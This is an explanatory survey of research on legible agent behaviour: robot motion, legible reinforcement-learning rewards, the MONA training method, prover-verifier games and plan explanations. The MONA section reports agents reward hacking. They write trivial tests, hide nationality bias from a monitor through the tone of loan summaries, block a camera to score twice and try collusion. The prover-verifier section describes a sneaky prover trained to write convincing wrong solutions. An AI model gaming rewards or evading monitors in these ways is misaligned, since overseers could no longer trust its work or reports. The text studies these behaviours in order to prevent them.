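| Part of the walk completed | Straight | 5 metres to the left | 10 metres to the left |
|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter | 54% | 65% | 75% |
| Half | 61% | 85% | 94% |
| Three quarters | 77% | 91% | 96% |

The legibility of a whole path is the average probability of the true goal along the way. Early moments count for more, because an early guess gives the observer more time to act on it. If the path takes time T, a common choice is

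legibility = ∫ P(true goal | path up to t)(T − t) dt / ∫ (T − t) dt

Calculated from the three points in the table alone, the scores are about 0.60, 0.76 and 0.85.

### How far to exaggerate

The 5-metre detour lengthens the walk by 1.2 metres and the 10-metre detour by 4.7 metres, so the second 5 metres of detour add much more distance than the first and improve legibility less. A program that maximises only legibility ignores the added distance. Yammanuru, Lusardi and colleagues (2026) found in *From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories* that the longer their program optimised a path for legibility, the more extreme the path became.

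*Generating Legible Motion* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2013) therefore sets a limit, called a trust region, on how far a path may depart from what the observer expects. In studies with novice users, optimising a path within this limit made it significantly more legible. Paths beyond the limit confused people and made them less confident that they knew the robot's intent. The formula can't predict this drop because it assumes that the agent must be heading for one of the listed goals, whereas a person who sees a robot arm swing out wildly may decide that it is broken.

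Legible plans can also become far longer than necessary. *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners* (Persiani and Hellström, 2021) used an ordinary planning program to generate up to 200 plans for each problem, then picked the plan with the highest legibility − γ × length. The tests covered ten problems in each of nine standard domains. The table compares the chosen plans with the shortest plans in four of those domains, when the simulated observer sees every action.

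| Domain | Legibility, γ = 0 | Length, γ = 0 | Legibility, γ = 0.01 | Length, γ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stacking blocks | 2.44 | 6.24 | 1.24 | 2.54 |
| Delivering packages | 3.08 | 3.21 | 1.43 | 1.17 |
| Kitchen tasks | 1.43 | 1.26 | 1.16 | 1.11 |
| Moving on a grid | 1.03 | 1.35 | 1.00 | 1.22 |

In domains such as block stacking, plans could include loops that raised the legibility score but made the plans less efficient. With γ = 0.1, plans were hardly longer than the shortest ones, but legibility rose by at most 8% in any domain. With γ = 0.01, package delivery plans became much more legible and only modestly less efficient, while on the grid the agent travelled 22% further with no gain in legibility. A developer can't assume that a weight that works in one task will suit another.

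An agent can sometimes make its purpose clearer with little or no extra work. *Teammates, Am I Clear?* (Faria, Melo and Paiva, 2025) gives the example of two partners assembling a cabinet. If one of them first collects all the pieces for the frame, the other can see that the drawers are left to do. Collecting each piece only when it is needed would take about the same amount of work but make the plan harder to recognize.

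### A reward for legible actions

To train a legible agent by reinforcement learning, a developer needs a reward for each action. Faria and colleagues use a *Policy Legible MDP*, a framework they had proposed earlier. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is the standard description of a task in terms of states, actions and rewards.) The environment has several possible objectives, each with its own reward function. An agent pursuing objective n receives, in place of the task reward, the probability that an observer would assign to n after seeing one action. If all objectives are equally likely beforehand, this is

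r_leg(s,a) = P(s,a | objective n) / Σ P(s,a | objective m), summed over all objectives m

Suppose there are two objectives, and the observer expects the following actions from an agent pursuing each. The numbers are invented.

| Action | Expected under objective 1 | Expected under objective 2 | Legible reward for objective 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward | 60% | 60% | 0.50 |
| Left | 35% | 4% | 0.90 |
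| Sharp left | 5% | 0.4% | 0.93 |
| Right | 0% | 35.6% | 0 |

The agent earns the most for turning sharp left, although an observer who knew its objective would expect this only 5% of the time. (The paper simplifies the reward to the top half of the fraction. Taken literally, that would favour going forward, because it drops the comparison with other objectives.)

Each reward depends only on the current state and action, so the agent doesn't need to remember its path, and standard learning methods work. But rewarding legibility alone can fail to train the agent to finish the task efficiently. If every step earns a positive reward and the episode ends at the goal, the agent can collect more reward by arriving late. *Observer-Aware Probabilistic Planning Under Partial Observability* (2025) reports a related problem with a different legibility reward, which became very small once the observer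 was nearly certain of the goal. The planner then had trouble finding a proper policy until the researchers added a second reward.

### The Mirror Agent Model

Persiani and Hellström keep the task in the agent's objective and add legibility with a weight. *The Mirror Agent Model* (Persiani and Hellström, 2022) sets out their general approach, in which the agent imagines an observer whose model has the same structure as its own. The observer knows the policies the agent might be following but not which one it has chosen. For reinforcement learning, the agent picks the action with the highest value of

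Q_leg(s,a) = Q(s,a) + α log P_H(π | s,a)

Q(s,a) is the action's value for the task, and P_H(π | s,a) is the probability the observer gives to the agent's true policy π after seeing the action. The developer trains the policies first and adds the second term afterwards, so changing α requires no retraining. The policies don't need destinations, so the method also works for tasks that go on indefinitely.

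The weight α sets how much the agent will give up to avoid an action that leaves its policy unclear. With four equally likely policies, an action that fits all of them equally well leaves the true one with a probability of 1/4. The agent will give up at most α ln 4, or about 1.39α, to avoid that action. If the best action pointed to another policy, the agent would give up more to avoid it.

The measurements come from an experiment in *Policy Regularization for Legible Behavior* (Persiani and Hellström, 2022). An agent moves through a tunnel with patches of four colours. It earns 1 point for each cell of its own colour and nothing for the others. If it hits an obstacle, it loses 10 points and starts again. The results are averages over 200 episodes.

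| α | Share of available reward collected | Tunnels completed | Observer's probability for the true policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 99% | 30% |
| 0.1 | 80% | 95% | 36% |
| 0.5 | 76% | 96% | 44% |
| 1 | 76% | 95% | 48% |
| 2 | 77% | 92% | 48% |
| 5 | 75% | 87% | 51% |

Without the extra term, the observer did little better than the 25% it would get by guessing. Most of the improvement came by α = 1, which reduced reward by 4 percentage points. Raising α from 1 to 5 increased legibility by only 3 points, while the share of tunnels the agent failed to complete rose from 5% to 13%.

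Persiani and Hellström say that the loss is noticeable only at high weights, but even α = 0.1 raised failures from 1% to 5%. This is probably because all four policies avoid obstacles, so an observer learns nothing about the agent's colour from seeing it swerve around one, and the agent earns no credit for legibility. At α = 5, the agent would give up almost 7 points to avoid an uninformative action, which is close to the 10 it loses in a collision. A developer should therefore put a separate limit on accidents instead of relying on the task reward to prevent them.

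In some layouts with a high α, the agent kept so far from another colour that it never touched its own colour, even with no obstacles in the way. The observer was a copy of the agent's network and no people took part, so the figures show only that a copy could identify the policy more easily. This is weaker evidence than if a person had done so.

### A leader that shows where it is going

Legibility can improve performance when a partner has to guess an agent's goal and act on that guess. Faria and colleagues tested this with simulated pairs. A leader knew the order in which the pair had to deal with the targets, and a follower had to infer it from the leader's movements. The leader was either "optimal", trained on the task reward, or legible, trained on the legible reward with a partner that followed the optimal policy. The follower always acted optimally for the target it inferred.

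In the first task, the pair collected six items of food on a grid, and both agents had to be present to pick up each one. The researchers ran 250 games with each kind of leader on each of seven grid sizes, from 5 × 5 to 20 × 20, and used the same starting positions for both. Pairs with a legible leader finished in significantly fewer steps on five of the seven grids. On the other two, 5 × 5 and 8 × 8, the difference was about one step in 39 and 55. On grids up to 8 × 8, followers of a legible leader identified each target between half a step and a full step sooner. On the three largest grids they did so about 8 to 17 steps sooner. (The paper calls this difference significant for every grid, but for the smallest it reports p = 0.08.)

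In the second task, two hunters chased seven prey that always moved away from them. On a 10 × 10 grid, pairs with a legible leader caught all the prey in about 90 steps, compared with 113 for pairs with an optimal leader. On larger grids, both kinds of pair took about the same time, roughly 135 steps at 15 × 15 and 315 at 20 × 20. Faria and colleagues suggest that an optimal leader's direct approach gives the prey less chance to cluster, which makes up for the follower's slower guesses. They propose that a leader could switch between legible and optimal behaviour as the situation changes.

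A legible leader can beat an optimal one because the optimal leader learned in a team where every agent was trained on the same task reward, apparently without having to guess the target. Its direct routes were best for a partner who already knew where to go. This is another case of unrealistic training partners, which legibility partly corrected.

The follower in these games was a program that inferred goals by Bayes' rule, so it was well suited to reading a legible leader. *Legible Robot Motion Planning* (Dragan, 2015) provides some evidence from people too. It tested predictable and legible motion in a physical task that people shared with a robot. The results suggested that such motion improved task performance, made the collaboration more fluent, and increased people's trust or comfort.

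### Observers who already know the goal

The detour helps the stranger in the park, but you know where your friend is going and expect the shortest path. Under the same cost model, the probability you assign to each path is proportional to exp(−length). The 5-metre detour is then about 3.4 times less likely than the straight path, and the 10-metre detour about 112 times less likely. You would therefore find the 10-metre detour the strangest route, even though it gives the stranger the most information.

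The extra term in the Mirror Agent Model shows where this conflict comes from. By Bayes' rule,

log P_H(π | s,a) = log P_H(a | π,s) − log(average of P_H(a | policy,s) over all policies) + constant

The first term favours actions that an observer who knows the policy would expect, much as an anchor does. The second penalises actions that are common to all the policies. An action that is unexpected under the agent's own policy, such as the sharp left turn in the earlier example, can still score well if it is even less expected under the others. Making an agent more legible can therefore make it less explicable, so that people see mistakes they would not otherwise have seen.

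A designer has to find out what the observer knows. One way is to show the same recorded action to two groups of people and tell only one group the goal. If only the uninformed group objects, a more legible action may help. If both groups object, the cause is probably something else, such as a false belief about the task, and exaggerating the movement could make matters worse. If only the informed group objects, the agent is probably exaggerating already.

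Designers can easily overlook what an observer already knows, as an example from Persiani and Hellström's work on plans shows. A scout robot searches a building full of toxic gas while a commander follows its position on a map that doesn't show obstacles. The robot announces its destination at the start, then takes a harder route over obstacles to keep that destination clear to the commander. But if the commander heard the announcement, the detour adds little, and repeating the announcement would take less effort.

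The observer's knowledge also changes during the task. Once the follower in the foraging game has correctly identified the next item, the leader gains nothing from exaggerating and should take the shortest route. An agent that tracks the observer's probable guess can make this switch by itself, as long as its estimate is good.

### Observers with different views

A legible movement only helps an observer who can see it. Nikolaidis, Dragan and Srinivasa pointed out in *Viewpoint-Based Legibility Optimization* that earlier methods assumed an observer who sees everything, but a real person watches from one place and may misjudge the motion from there. How often the observer looks also matters. In a maze from *Observer-Aware Probabilistic Planning Under Partial Observability*, the agent's best policy for revealing its goal depended on the probability that the observer would see each step.

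Yammanuru and colleagues used simulation to test how an observer's limited view affects legibility. They calculated the most legible path for an observer who sees everything, then scored it for one who sees only part of the area. The path scored 0.333, below the 0.440 of a straight line, because it curved away from the other goals and largely out of this observer's view. A path planned for the limited view scored 0.452, barely better than the straight line, because staying in view meant moving towards the wrong goals.

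When several people are watching, the agent can calculate a weighted sum of its legibility to each of them. Yammanuru and colleagues also allow negative weights, for observers from whom the agent should hide its goal. In one test, a friendly and a hostile observer had partly overlapping views. The program found a path that raised legibility to the friendly observer from 0.438 to 0.540 and never entered the hostile observer's view. When one observer's view lay entirely inside the other's, the agent couldn't separate them. In a case where the friendly observer had four times the hostile one's weight, legibility to the friendly observer fell from 0.431 to 0.390.

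These weights don't settle what to do when a stranger and a friend watch the same walk. Both are friendly, but the stranger needs the detour and the friend finds it odd. A moderate exaggeration is a reasonable compromise, since the 5-metre detour gives the stranger most of the information and surprises the friend far less than the 10-metre one.

### Setting the degree of legibility

Two recent systems let a robot vary how much it exaggerates its movements. Both use diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it in steps to generate a movement.

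In *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models*, Shi, Grislain and colleagues (2025) let the designer set a robot's movement on a scale from −1 (most ambiguous) through 0 (most predictable) to 1 (most legible). They trained the system on a wide variety of curved paths, each labelled with its rank on this scale. In simulated tasks where a robot reached for one of two blocks, legibility changed smoothly with the setting, and the robot always reached the right block. At the top setting, the system matched an earlier one that could produce only highly legible movements.

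*Encoding Predictability and Legibility for Style-Conditioned Diffusion Policy* (Jacquet Crétides, Abrini and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to automate the choice between legible and efficient movement, which the designer would otherwise have to make. The robot moves legibly if another object lies inside an ellipse around its route, and efficiently if not. The team first trained a general model on 200 demonstrations, then trained one small add-on with the most legible fifth of these and another with the most efficient fifth.

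The table gives the results for a simulated arm reaching for a block. *Separation* measures how far the arm stays from the other block, with more weight on the early part of the movement. Both scores are scaled to the range found in the demonstrations, and higher is better.

| System | Separation, ambiguous scenes | Efficiency, ambiguous scenes | Separation, clear scenes | Efficiency, clear scenes |
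|---|---|---|---|---|
| General model | 0.52 | 0.67 | 0.43 | 0.65 |
| Always legible | 0.89 | 0.13 | 0.67 | 0.31 |
| Adapts to the scene | 0.70 | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.80 |

The adaptive system gave up efficiency only where the goal was unclear, and in clear scenes it was more efficient than the general model. All the systems reached the target more than 98% of the time. Neither group has tested its system with human observers, and distance from the wrong block only roughly indicates whether a person would guess the right one.

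The ellipse also depends on where the objects are but not on what the person knows. If someone asks the robot for the blue block and a pink one is next to it, the arm will still swing wide to show that it is going for the blue one.

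## Language models judged step by step

Developers also use reinforcement learning to train language models, the programs behind chatbots, to write code or review documents in several steps. They can reward a model for the final result, which may teach it steps that nobody understands. They can instead reward each step that an *overseer*, a person or another program, judges sensible.

Few of the tasks people give language models have a result as clear as a win in Go. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) say that when a reward may be flawed, a strategy nobody understands could be a discovery, like move 37, or *reward hacking*, in which an agent earns a high reward in a way its designer would not want. People can't always tell which it is.

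### Approval instead of later results

MONA stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent learns to choose the action a in state s that maximises

r(s,a) + expected later rewards

With MONA, it maximises

r(s,a) + r_A(s,a)

The second term, r_A, is the *approval reward*. It is the overseer's estimate, made without seeing the results, of how much the action will help with the rest of the task. Training gives a step no credit for anything that happens after it. The agent can still learn to carry out a long plan, but only if the overseer approves of the individual steps.

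In the first section's example, actions A and B have immediate rewards of 2 and 0. An overseer who foresees the later rewards gives A an approval of 0.9 and B 4.5, so the agent chooses B, as an ordinary agent would. An overseer who doesn't foresee them approves of neither, so the agent chooses A. An agent penalized for perceived mistakes would still choose B if B's advantage were large enough, but under MONA an advantage that the overseer can't foresee has no effect, however large it is.

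Unlike potential-based shaping, approval can change which policy is best, because the agent never has to pay it back through later rewards.

Farquhar and colleagues prove that MONA finds an optimal policy if the approval equals the true value of the situation an action leads to. If the approval instead reflects how well an expert would do from there, the agent does at least as well as the expert, because at each step it picks the action that would be best if the expert then took over. MONA can therefore do better than imitating people. If the overseer's estimates are never wrong by more than ε, the chosen action is worse than the best one by at most 2ε, although these losses can add up over many steps.

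### One task trained both ways

One of the paper's experiments uses a two-step task. The model first writes tests for a programming problem. The overseer rewards correct tests but does not check how much of the problem they cover. The model then writes a program and earns a reward based on the share of its own tests that the program passes.

Suppose the model can write ten varied tests or repeat one easy test ten times. With invented numbers, the rewards are as follows.

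| | Varied tests | One easy test repeated |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for the tests | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Reward for the program | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Credit for the first step, ordinary training | 0.80 | 1.10 |
| Credit for the first step, MONA | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Ordinary training teaches the model to repeat the easy test, because this makes the second step easier. MONA gives it no reason to prefer either option. If the overseer slightly favoured varied tests and gave them 0.12, a MONA agent would learn to write them. An ordinary agent would still repeat the easy test, because that would earn it 0.28 more in total.

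Both methods reward the second step in the same way, so the MONA agent still learns to write programs that pass its tests.

### Three experiments

Farquhar and colleagues compared the two methods in three environments, using the same rewards for both. The methods differed only in whether later rewards counted towards earlier steps.

In the programming task, the agent was Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, and a fixed copy of it judged the tests. The researchers trained the agent on 649 problems and evaluated it on another 500, running each method ten times. They told the agent to act like a bad programmer because it was otherwise too good at these problems for training to improve it. After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent was writing trivial tests and incorrect programs that passed them. It earned more of the training reward than the MONA agent but did worse on a separate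 set of good tests.

In the second environment, the agent summarised a loan application and then accepted or rejected it using only the summary. A monitor, also a language model, penalised summaries that mentioned the applicant's nationality. In the invented data, the applicant's cash flow indicated the right decision 70% of the time, and nationality always did. The agent scored 1 point for a right decision and −1 for a wrong one, so an agent that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

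The MONA agent scored about 0.4 and the ordinary agent scored higher, although the monitor hardly ever penalised either. The ordinary agent had learned to describe the same facts more negatively for one nationality than for the other. When the researchers changed only the nationality on the applications, the ordinary agent's performance fell sharply, while the MONA agent's stayed about the same.

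At one point the researchers accidentally reversed the monitor's reward, so that it encouraged the agent to mention nationality. The results were much the same, probably because the model tended not to mention nationality even before training. The improvement in this experiment therefore seems to come mostly from withholding credit for later results, and little of it from the overseer's approval.

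The last environment, Camera Dropbox, is a 4 × 4 grid where the agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it sees a box go in, but the agent can block its view and push in two boxes for twice the reward. An ordinary agent learned to block the camera and a MONA agent did not. The approval came from a policy that already did the task as intended. When the researchers added random errors to the approval, the agent failed at the task more often, unless they let it learn from rewards a few steps ahead. Even with large errors, they could find a number of steps that let the agent do well without blocking the camera.

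The researchers also built an auction game, where they expected ordinary agents to learn to collude. The agents tried collusion but didn't settle on it, so ordinary training does not always produce such strategies, even when they are profitable.

These experiments are good evidence that MONA can prevent reward hacking that an overseer fails to notice. They are much weaker evidence about how much MONA reduces performance, because none of the three environments contained a *good* strategy that the overseer could not foresee. The experiments also had no human overseers.

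### How to obtain approval

The overseer must not base approval on what happens after the action. Farquhar and colleagues tested outcome-based approval in the loan task by passing each summary to a fixed copy of the model and using the quality of the copy's decision as the approval. The agent learned to influence the copy through the tone of the summary, and nationality affected the decisions again.

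The researchers describe a range of safer options. The most cautious overseer approves an action only if it would help the overseer finish the task, which rules out any plan the overseer couldn't carry out. A less restrictive overseer estimates how useful the action will be if the agent carries on. This overseer only has to recognise a good plan, not invent one, and the researchers expect this to be the right choice in many cases.

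An overseer can also use a better predictor, such as a research team or a prediction market, where people bet on what will happen. This should allow some good actions that a single overseer would reject. But an action may still be approved for the wrong reason. In the loan task, traders in a market might notice the hidden clue to nationality, correctly predict a high reward and bid up the approval.

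### The strategies MONA gives up

Farquhar and colleagues accept that a MONA agent will not learn good strategies that its overseer can't foresee. They say move 37 would be difficult, if not impossible, to achieve with MONA, because the foresight behind it surprised people. In Go, this limitation would weaken play without any benefit, since the reward is already correct. The case for MONA is stronger when the reward may be wrong and a mistake could do serious harm.

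*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) did not recommend MONA for the systems of the time. It advised developers to monitor agents more closely first, and to consider MONA where they could not tolerate even rare hidden failures. Training without later rewards lowers performance, and the paper presents approval as a way to recover some of that performance.

Developers can compromise by letting the agent learn from rewards a few steps ahead and using approval for everything beyond that. A longer horizon usually raises both the return and the risk of reward hacking, but Farquhar and colleagues construct a small example where an agent that considers one step earns 91 points and an agent that considers two steps loses 91.

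MONA also doesn't prevent reward hacking within a single step. In the programming task, the agent could still write a program that only lists the expected answers to its tests, or learn to win approval by making an action sound better than it is. The developer therefore has to keep each step small enough for the overseer to judge.

### Learned approval

Camera Dropbox calculated approval from a policy that already solved the task, but a developer would not normally have such a policy. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, replaced this with approval from a trained model. One program learned to predict whether an action belonged to the intended behaviour, and another learned to predict whether it belonged to reward hacking. The approval was the difference between their predictions.

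| Agent | Reward hacking | Intended behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with calculated approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with learned approval, best run | 0.0% | 11.9% |

The first two rows come from data that the original team released, so they aren't an independent replication. In the last row, the agent avoided reward hacking but usually failed at the task. Heath trained it for only 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and attributes the failures to too little training. Too little training could also explain the lack of reward hacking, because an agent that has barely learned to push a box into the hole may not have had time to learn to cheat.

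Heath's method also needs training examples of reward hacking, whereas MONA is attractive mainly because it should work when nobody can identify the bad behaviour. A more useful test would be to train the approval model only on people's judgements of which steps look sensible, then run the agent for the full million steps.

### The prover-verifier game

MONA changes how an agent gets credit for its steps. A developer can instead keep rewarding correct answers and add a reward for making the written solution legible (easy to check).

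In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) first trained a model from OpenAI's GPT-4 family on grade-school maths problems, rewarding it only for correct answers. It became very accurate, but its solutions grew longer, solved each problem in several ways and eventually became largely unintelligible. People with 45 seconds to check a solution became slower and less accurate as the model's training went on.

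Their remedy is a game with three roles:

- The *helpful prover* writes solutions that should be correct and convincing.
- The *sneaky prover* writes solutions that should be wrong and convincing.
- The *verifier*, a much smaller model, estimates whether a solution is correct.

The two provers are the same model given different instructions. In the main experiment, the verifier used about a thousandth of the computing power that went into the prover. The idea is that a solution has to be clear for such a weak model to tell it from a convincing fake.

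Training takes place in rounds:

1. The researchers train the verifier on correct and incorrect solutions from the original model and the provers of earlier rounds.
2. They train the prover by reinforcement learning, using the new verifier's scores and the known answers to the problems.
3. They add the new solutions to the verifier's training data, reset both models to their starting points and repeat.

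Over the rounds, the verifier gets better at spotting errors, and the sneaky prover needs more training to fool it.

The prover's reward depends on how the verifier's score for a solution compares with the average for several attempts at the same problem in the same role. A solution that scores no higher than the average gets −1. A solution that scores 0.6 above it gets 0.6 if it suits the role and −0.6 if it doesn't. A helpful prover is therefore penalized more for a correct solution that scores no higher than average (−1) than for a wrong one that scores 0.6 above average (−0.6).

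Kirchner and colleagues put convincingness first because giving a fixed penalty to any solution that didn't suit the prover's role worked worse. With the fixed penalty, the helpful and sneaky provers kept writing in clearly different styles. The researchers suspect that a verifier can then tell the two apart by style without learning to check the maths.

The results also depended on the verifier's size. Training became unstable and the solutions were poor when the verifier was a tenth the size of the one in the main experiment. When the verifier was as large as the prover, it did not become harder to fool, and the prover's solutions were accurate but hard to understand. The researchers couldn't rule out that better training settings would have fixed both problems.

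### The legibility tax

The helpful prover became more accurate over the rounds but remained less accurate than the model trained only for correct answers. This gap is called the *legibility tax*. Kim and Lee, who later tried to remove it, put the prover's accuracy at 60% and the other model's at 80%.

Kirchner and colleagues tested whether people could check the solutions by collecting 15,983 judgements from 75 people, again with 45 seconds for each solution. Checkers became faster and more accurate as the helpful prover's training progressed. By the end, the prover solved many more problems than the original model, and its solutions were about as easy to check as the original model's. The game therefore prevented the loss of clarity that usually came with higher accuracy.

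People also became worse over the rounds at judging the sneaky prover's deliberately misleading solutions, but this evidence is weaker because it comes from a pilot study with ten checkers. The checkers saw the rounds in order over about a month, so practice or tiredness may have affected the trend.

The main result is still encouraging because the researchers trained the provers against a small model, and the benefit carried over to people. But the training needs problems with known answers, which grade-school maths provides, and most adults could check these solutions if they had more time. It is not yet known whether the method would help with problems that people can't solve.

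Part of the tax may arise because the prover has to use the same text to work out the answer and to explain it. Kirchner and colleagues suggested that one model could reason in any form and a second could then turn the result into a clear solution. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes a related trade-off that some researchers call a "monitorability tax", in which developers train a model's reasoning less intensively to keep it transparent.

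### Solving first and rewriting afterwards

Kim and Lee (2026) tested this suggestion in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*. They trained a *solver* only to find correct answers and then left it unchanged. A second model, the *translator*, learned to rewrite the solver's work so that a small verifier could check it. The translator had to keep the solver's answer, and when it did, rewriting could not lower accuracy.

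As in the original game, the translator had a sneaky role, in which it wrote convincing solutions with wrong answers. The solver and translator started from Llama 2, a language model with 7 billion parameters, and the verifier started from a model with 1.5 billion. The table shows accuracy on 1,024 new maths problems.

| System | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Original model | 9.6% |
| Trained solver | 57.0% |
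| Solver with translator | 56.9% |
| Ordinary prover-verifier game | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so adding it barely reduced accuracy. This is good evidence that separating the two jobs can avoid the loss.

The comparison with the ordinary game is less reliable. The ordinary game's accuracy was 34.7 points below the solver's, compared with a gap of 20 points in the original experiment. Kim and Lee used different models and changed several training details. Their ordinary prover also could not reason before writing its solution, which they acknowledge could be another main cause of the gap. Letting that prover reason privately first would show how much of the improvement comes from having a separate translator.

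Kim and Lee did not test whether people found the rewritten solutions easier to check. They say that the solutions generally became shorter and more structured, and they give one example. A library lent 42 books yesterday and three times as many today, and the question asks for the total. After eight rounds, the translator's solution calculates 42 × 3 = 126 and then gives the answer 168, without showing that 42 + 126 = 168. The sneaky version contains the same two steps but gives the answer 126. A reader can tell which is right only by working out the missing step. One example can't show how common this problem is, but it shows why a study with people is necessary.

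The translator also has to keep the solver's answer when it is wrong, as it was on 43% of the test problems. Kim and Lee's reward discourages the translator from making wrong answers highly convincing, but this requires knowing the correct answers during training. They also count a translation as faithful if it gives the same final answer as the solver, even if the reasoning is different. A reader may be able to use such a translation to check the answer, but can't rely on it to learn how the solver found that answer.

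### Rewriting an action

The same separation works for some actions. A programming agent can try dozens of strange changes in a private copy of a project, then submit the one that works as a short series of clear edits. The reviewer doesn't have to follow the experiments, and the program works just as well.

An agent can experiment with a program first and tidy up its work later because nobody acts on the early attempts and the agent can change how it presents the result without changing what the program does. But if it sends an email or deletes the only copy of a file during its experiments, it can't undo that by writing a tidy account afterwards.

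A move in a game usually fails the second condition. AlphaGo could search through strange continuations in private, but it had to place its stone on one point. It couldn't make that move look more conventional without playing a different one, which might have had a lower chance of winning. The same is true of a hint in Hanabi, because the partner acts on the hint itself. An agent can look for another action that is equally good and seems more sensible, as the Omit agent did when it left people's targets alone. If there is no such action, it has to give up some performance or explain the action it takes.

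Separation also doesn't correct a flawed reward. If a solver learns to pass trivial tests with a bad program, a translator can make the program easy to read, but the solver has already learned the wrong thing. A developer who trusts the reward can therefore let the solver find the answer freely and have a translator rewrite it. If the reward may be wrong, the case for judging each step in advance is stronger, even though the agent will miss some good strategies.

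## Explaining the action instead of removing it

If no ordinary-looking action is as good as the odd one, a developer can keep the agent's policy and change what people believe about it. The agent loses no return on the task, but the developer has to work out what to tell people, and people have to understand and believe it.

### The smallest sufficient explanation

An observer objects to a plan when some other plan looks cheaper in their own model of the task. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017), in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, therefore treat an explanation as a correction to that model. The agent looks for a set of changes E after which its plan π is the cheapest:

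cost of π in (M_H + E) = lowest cost of any plan in (M_H + E)

In *model reconciliation*, the agent changes the observer's model, M_H, by adding true facts or withdrawing false ones. The agent can satisfy the condition by listing every difference between its own model and M_H, but it usually needs to mention only a few.

Suppose a hospital robot takes the long corridor to a ward, and its supervisor has an out-of-date map.

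| Route | Time on the supervisor's map | What the robot knows |
|---|---|---|
| Short corridor | 5 minutes | Blocked |
| Through the storeroom | 7 minutes | Door locked |
| Long corridor | 9 minutes | Open |
| Through the basement | 12 minutes | Lift broken |

The supervisor thinks the robot is wasting 4 minutes by taking the long corridor. If it tells her only that the short corridor is blocked, she will wonder why it didn't go through the storeroom. Once she also knows that the storeroom door is locked, the long corridor is the best route on her map. The robot doesn't need to mention the broken lift, because she already thought the basement route was slower than the long corridor. The smallest sufficient explanation, called a *minimally complete explanation*, contains only the blocked corridor and the locked door.

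A later explanation can undo an earlier one. Suppose a new passage would get the robot to the ward in 6 minutes, but the fire door at its far end is locked. The supervisor knows about neither the passage nor the lock. The next day, the robot uses the passage for another job and tells her it exists. She still doesn't know about the lock, so the previous day's trip looks like a mistake again. A *minimally monotonic explanation* prevents this by including just enough extra facts, such as the locked fire door, that no later explanation can overturn it. It suits a robot that will work with the same person for months.

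People explain plans in a similar way when they do it themselves. In an empirical follow-up, *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2018) asked 22 people to play the robot and correct a teammate's faulty map. The 12 who could say as much as they liked mostly listed every difference between the maps, while the ten who had to be brief mostly gave minimally complete explanations. Participants were more confident that map corrections were necessary than that they were sufficient, and some added notes comparing the plan's cost with the cost of the route their teammate probably expected.

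The method assumes that the agent knows what the observer believes. *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (2026) calls this unrealistic for robots that assist people, and uses a language model to predict from the person's question how their beliefs differ from the robot's. *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021) lets the person ask about a particular alternative, which the program adds to the planning problem as a constraint. If the supervisor asks why the robot didn't use the storeroom, the robot can plan again with the storeroom required and report that no such plan exists, without needing her whole map.

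The smallest explanation isn't always the best. Several may be equally small, and according to the survey *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020), people value them differently even when they are equivalent in theory.

### Balancing the plan against the explanation

The agent can also choose a plan that is slightly worse but easier to explain. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2017), in *Balancing Explicability and Explanations*, choose the plan and the explanation together, by minimising

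number of facts in E + α × (cost of π − lowest possible cost)

Both costs come from the agent's own model, but the plan must be optimal in the observer's corrected model. The weight α is the number of facts the agent would state to save one unit of cost. At α = 0, the agent picks the plan that needs the least explaining. When α is high enough, it picks whichever of its own lowest-cost plans needs the shortest explanation.

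In the paper's example, a robot works in a collapsed building, supervised by a commander whose map predates the collapse. Rubble blocks the route she expects it to take. The robot could slowly clear a different passage, and would then have to tell her only that the expected route is blocked. The route that takes the least effort runs through gaps where walls have fallen, and to justify it the robot must also report two new openings. It therefore takes this route when α times the effort saved is more than 2, the number of additional facts.

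The one-fact explanation has a drawback that the formula doesn't include. Everything the robot says is true, but the commander now believes that clearing the passage is the best option, and the robot knows that it isn't. If she sends a rescue team the same way, they will miss the faster route. An agent that gives a short explanation for a compromise plan should also say that a better plan exists.

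The researchers tested plans and explanations like these in a game in which 27 participants played the commander. The plans compared as follows, averaged over the cases in the study.

| Plan | Facts to explain | Cost to the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Robot's optimal plan | 2.5 | 5.5 |
| Balanced plan | 1 | 8.5 |
| Plan the commander expects | 0 | 16 |

Moving from the expected plan to the balanced one lowers the plan's cost by 7.5 units and requires the robot to state one fact. Moving from the balanced plan to the optimal one saves another 3 units but requires 1.5 more facts, a saving of 2 units per fact. On these averages, the robot should follow expectations if the cost of stating a fact is above 7.5 units, use the balanced plan if it is between 2 and 7.5, and use its optimal plan if it is below 2. For a Mars rover with a poor radio link, the cost might be above 7.5. The averages come from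 different sets of maps, so the thresholds are only a rough guide.

### How the 27 participants responded

Each participant saw 12 maps and had to say whether the robot's plan was optimal or merely workable. Participants gained 50 points for a right answer, lost 20 for a wrong one, and lost 5 for asking for an explanation. They could also pass.

Observers asked for explanations about as often with balanced plans as with optimal ones, because both looked suboptimal on their maps. They asked much less often with expected plans. A balanced plan therefore shortens the explanation but looks no better than an optimal one until the explanation is given. If the observer may never receive the explanation, a balanced plan takes the robot an extra 3 units and still appears to be a mistake, so the robot should choose either the expected plan or its own best one.

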